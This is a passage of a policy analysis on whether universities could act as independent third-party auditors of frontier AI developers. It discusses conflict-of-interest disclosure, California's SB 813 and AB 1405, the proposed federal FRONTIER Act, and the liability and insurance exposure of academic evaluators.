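Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the checklist misses many ordinary conflicts. Its employment question covers only work for the developer or its direct competitors during the evaluation, so someone who left last month or has a job offer can answer "no". The journal PNAS, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. He points out that one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing it, and that METR still recorded "no" for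 simultaneous employment.

That answer was accurate, and readers could find out about the job talks because METR disclosed them in its own list, which is Bak-Coleman's source. This is a partial defence of METR but a weaker defence of the checklist, since a less scrupulous evaluator could have given the same answer and disclosed nothing more. AEF-1's general duty to disclose conflicts would arguably cover a job offer too, but people are more likely to admit a conflict if a form asks about it directly.

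Bak-Coleman also makes a good objection about competitors. AEF-1 bars the developer under review from controlling the evaluator but doesn't expressly bar a rival developer from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, and Bak-Coleman accepts that the public announcements don't establish that Anthropic has any control. He also criticises how the standard treats friends and family, and says it doesn't address donors' stakes in AI companies or evaluators who hope to be invited back.

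The Forum has offered little argument for its side so far. People involved in the project answered his first post by pointing him to AEF-1, which prompted this post. Of his objections, the hope of future access is the hardest to address with any disclosure rule, because every evaluator of unreleased models has that hope, though a tenured professor has it less than most.

Stricter disclosure rules might favour universities. Scientists with American federal health grants already have to tell their institution about significant financial interests, including those of spouses and dependent children, and a reviewing group could use the university office that handles those forms. But a 48-month rule would also show how many doctoral students have had summer internships at a developer. Disclosing an internship needn't exclude a student from a review, though a group in which everyone had done one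 would have to explain how it could review impartially.

### California's two laws

In September 2026 California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors. One of them, SB 813, lets auditors seek official recognition as "independent verification organizations" (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). It lists an "academic institution" among the possible auditors. By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria, which will cover technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the party under review. Auditors may charge market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

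A university centre could probably meet these criteria, but an ordinary research group would find it harder, because the agency must consider cybersecurity lapses and inadequate record-keeping when deciding whether to suspend an auditor. Recognition also has limited value for now, since the law doesn't require any developer to hire a recognised auditor.

Under AB 1405, nobody may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California from January 2029 without registering. The term means an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a group that tests a public chatbot and publishes a paper wouldn't have to register. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines an auditor as "a person, partnership, or corporation" and doesn't mention universities. This probably matters little, because the University of California and many private universities are legally corporations.

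Several of the law's conditions would affect a university team:

- Someone working on an audit may not seek or negotiate a job with the audited company. A student in her last year would have to postpone an application or leave the audit.
- The auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Most former interns would pass, unless they had worked on the system in question.
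- The auditor may not evaluate work that it materially designed for the company. A university that built a custom safety test for Anthropic couldn't audit that test, but a public benchmark that Anthropic chose to use should be fine.
- The auditor must keep its evidence for ten years, about twice as long as a doctorate takes. The university would have to store the records itself, since the people who made them will have left.

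Registered accountants can satisfy some of these rules by following their profession's existing standards. Universities get no such shortcut.

Fees might also deter small groups. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports an estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If auditors split $5 million equally, each would pay $50,000 a year if there were 100 of them, or $5,000 if there were 1,000. Having 1,000 auditors is more plausible because the law covers AI systems of every kind.

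### The FRONTIER Act

The federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, is much more demanding. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. The bill, which OpenAI supports, would stop states from passing new laws on third-party audits of frontier developers, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*.

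The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two roles for outside reviewers. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a federally licensed verification organisation. That organisation would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, and would report at least every six months.

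A university might fail the first test because of its endowment. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has "a financial interest in the other", and the clause sets no minimum amount. Google and Microsoft are among the largest companies on the stock market, so nearly every university with an endowment owns some of their shares, if only through an index fund. Read literally, the clause would bar these universities from auditing either company. A regulation could exempt small holdings, or a university could set up a separate company with no endowment. Johns Hopkins already runs its physics laboratory through a limited liability company. If a university owns the company, though, the university's financial interests might still count as the company's.

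To get a licence as a verification organisation, an applicant must show "independence from the artificial intelligence industry", which is broader than independence from one developer. The Commerce Department would write the details within 180 days of the Act's passage, including rules on funding sources and a self-audit of personnel and leadership. A university with company-funded laboratories and professors on leave at OpenAI could have difficulty qualifying, depending on how strict the rules were.

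The deadlines would rule out an ordinary research group in any case. After a developer responds to a report, the verifier has seven days to judge whether the response is adequate. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. It can also lose its licence if its methods become obsolete. Only a permanent staff could meet these requirements, so the licence suits a standing centre or a separate organisation.

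Ordinary research groups could work as subcontractors. A licensed verifier may give part of an assessment to a body with specialised expertise, so a biology group could test the model for one danger while the verifier handled the rest. The verifier would stay responsible for the report, but the group would have to follow the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality. This seems the most realistic official role for an ordinary group, provided its university accepts the confidentiality terms.

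Licensing also risks capture and "regulatory moats", which the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, warns about in a paper cited in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Firms that win the first licences could help set expectations that only they can meet. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office report every year on barriers to entry, which would at least make the problem visible.

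### Whether liability would deter universities

A university may worry about being sued if a model it approved causes a disaster. The FRONTIER Act would largely remove that worry for licensed verifiers, who would be immune from claims over a catastrophic risk that materialises unless the plaintiff proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The immunity doesn't clearly extend to subcontractors. Under the bill they "stand in the place" of the verifier, but that sentence goes on to list obligations, and the immunity clause mentions only licensed organisations. Until this is settled, a university working as a subcontractor should ask the verifier to cover its legal costs.

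The immunity also doesn't cover the accident a university is most likely to have. If a student loses a laptop containing a developer's training methods, the developer could still sue, because its loss doesn't come from a catastrophic risk.

California's laws give auditors no comparable protection. Under SB 813, failing to follow one of its standards doesn't by itself create liability, but an injured person could still try to sue for negligence. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's Supreme Court limited the claims that investors can bring against careless accountants. The legal risk is greater when someone is physically injured. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the magazine that had given them its seal of approval. Courts haven't settled which precedent fits an AI audit, so a cautious university would publish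 what it tested and found and avoid declaring a model safe.

Neither California law requires auditors to carry insurance, and neither do the FRONTIER Act's provisions on auditors and verifiers. A university would probably want insurance anyway, but may find it hard to buy. Brundage and colleagues report that insurers have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. A standing centre could spread the cost of a specialised policy over ten reviews a year, while an ordinary group would have to spread it over one or two. A group that tests public models as research faces less risk, because it certifies nothing and holds none of the developer's secrets.
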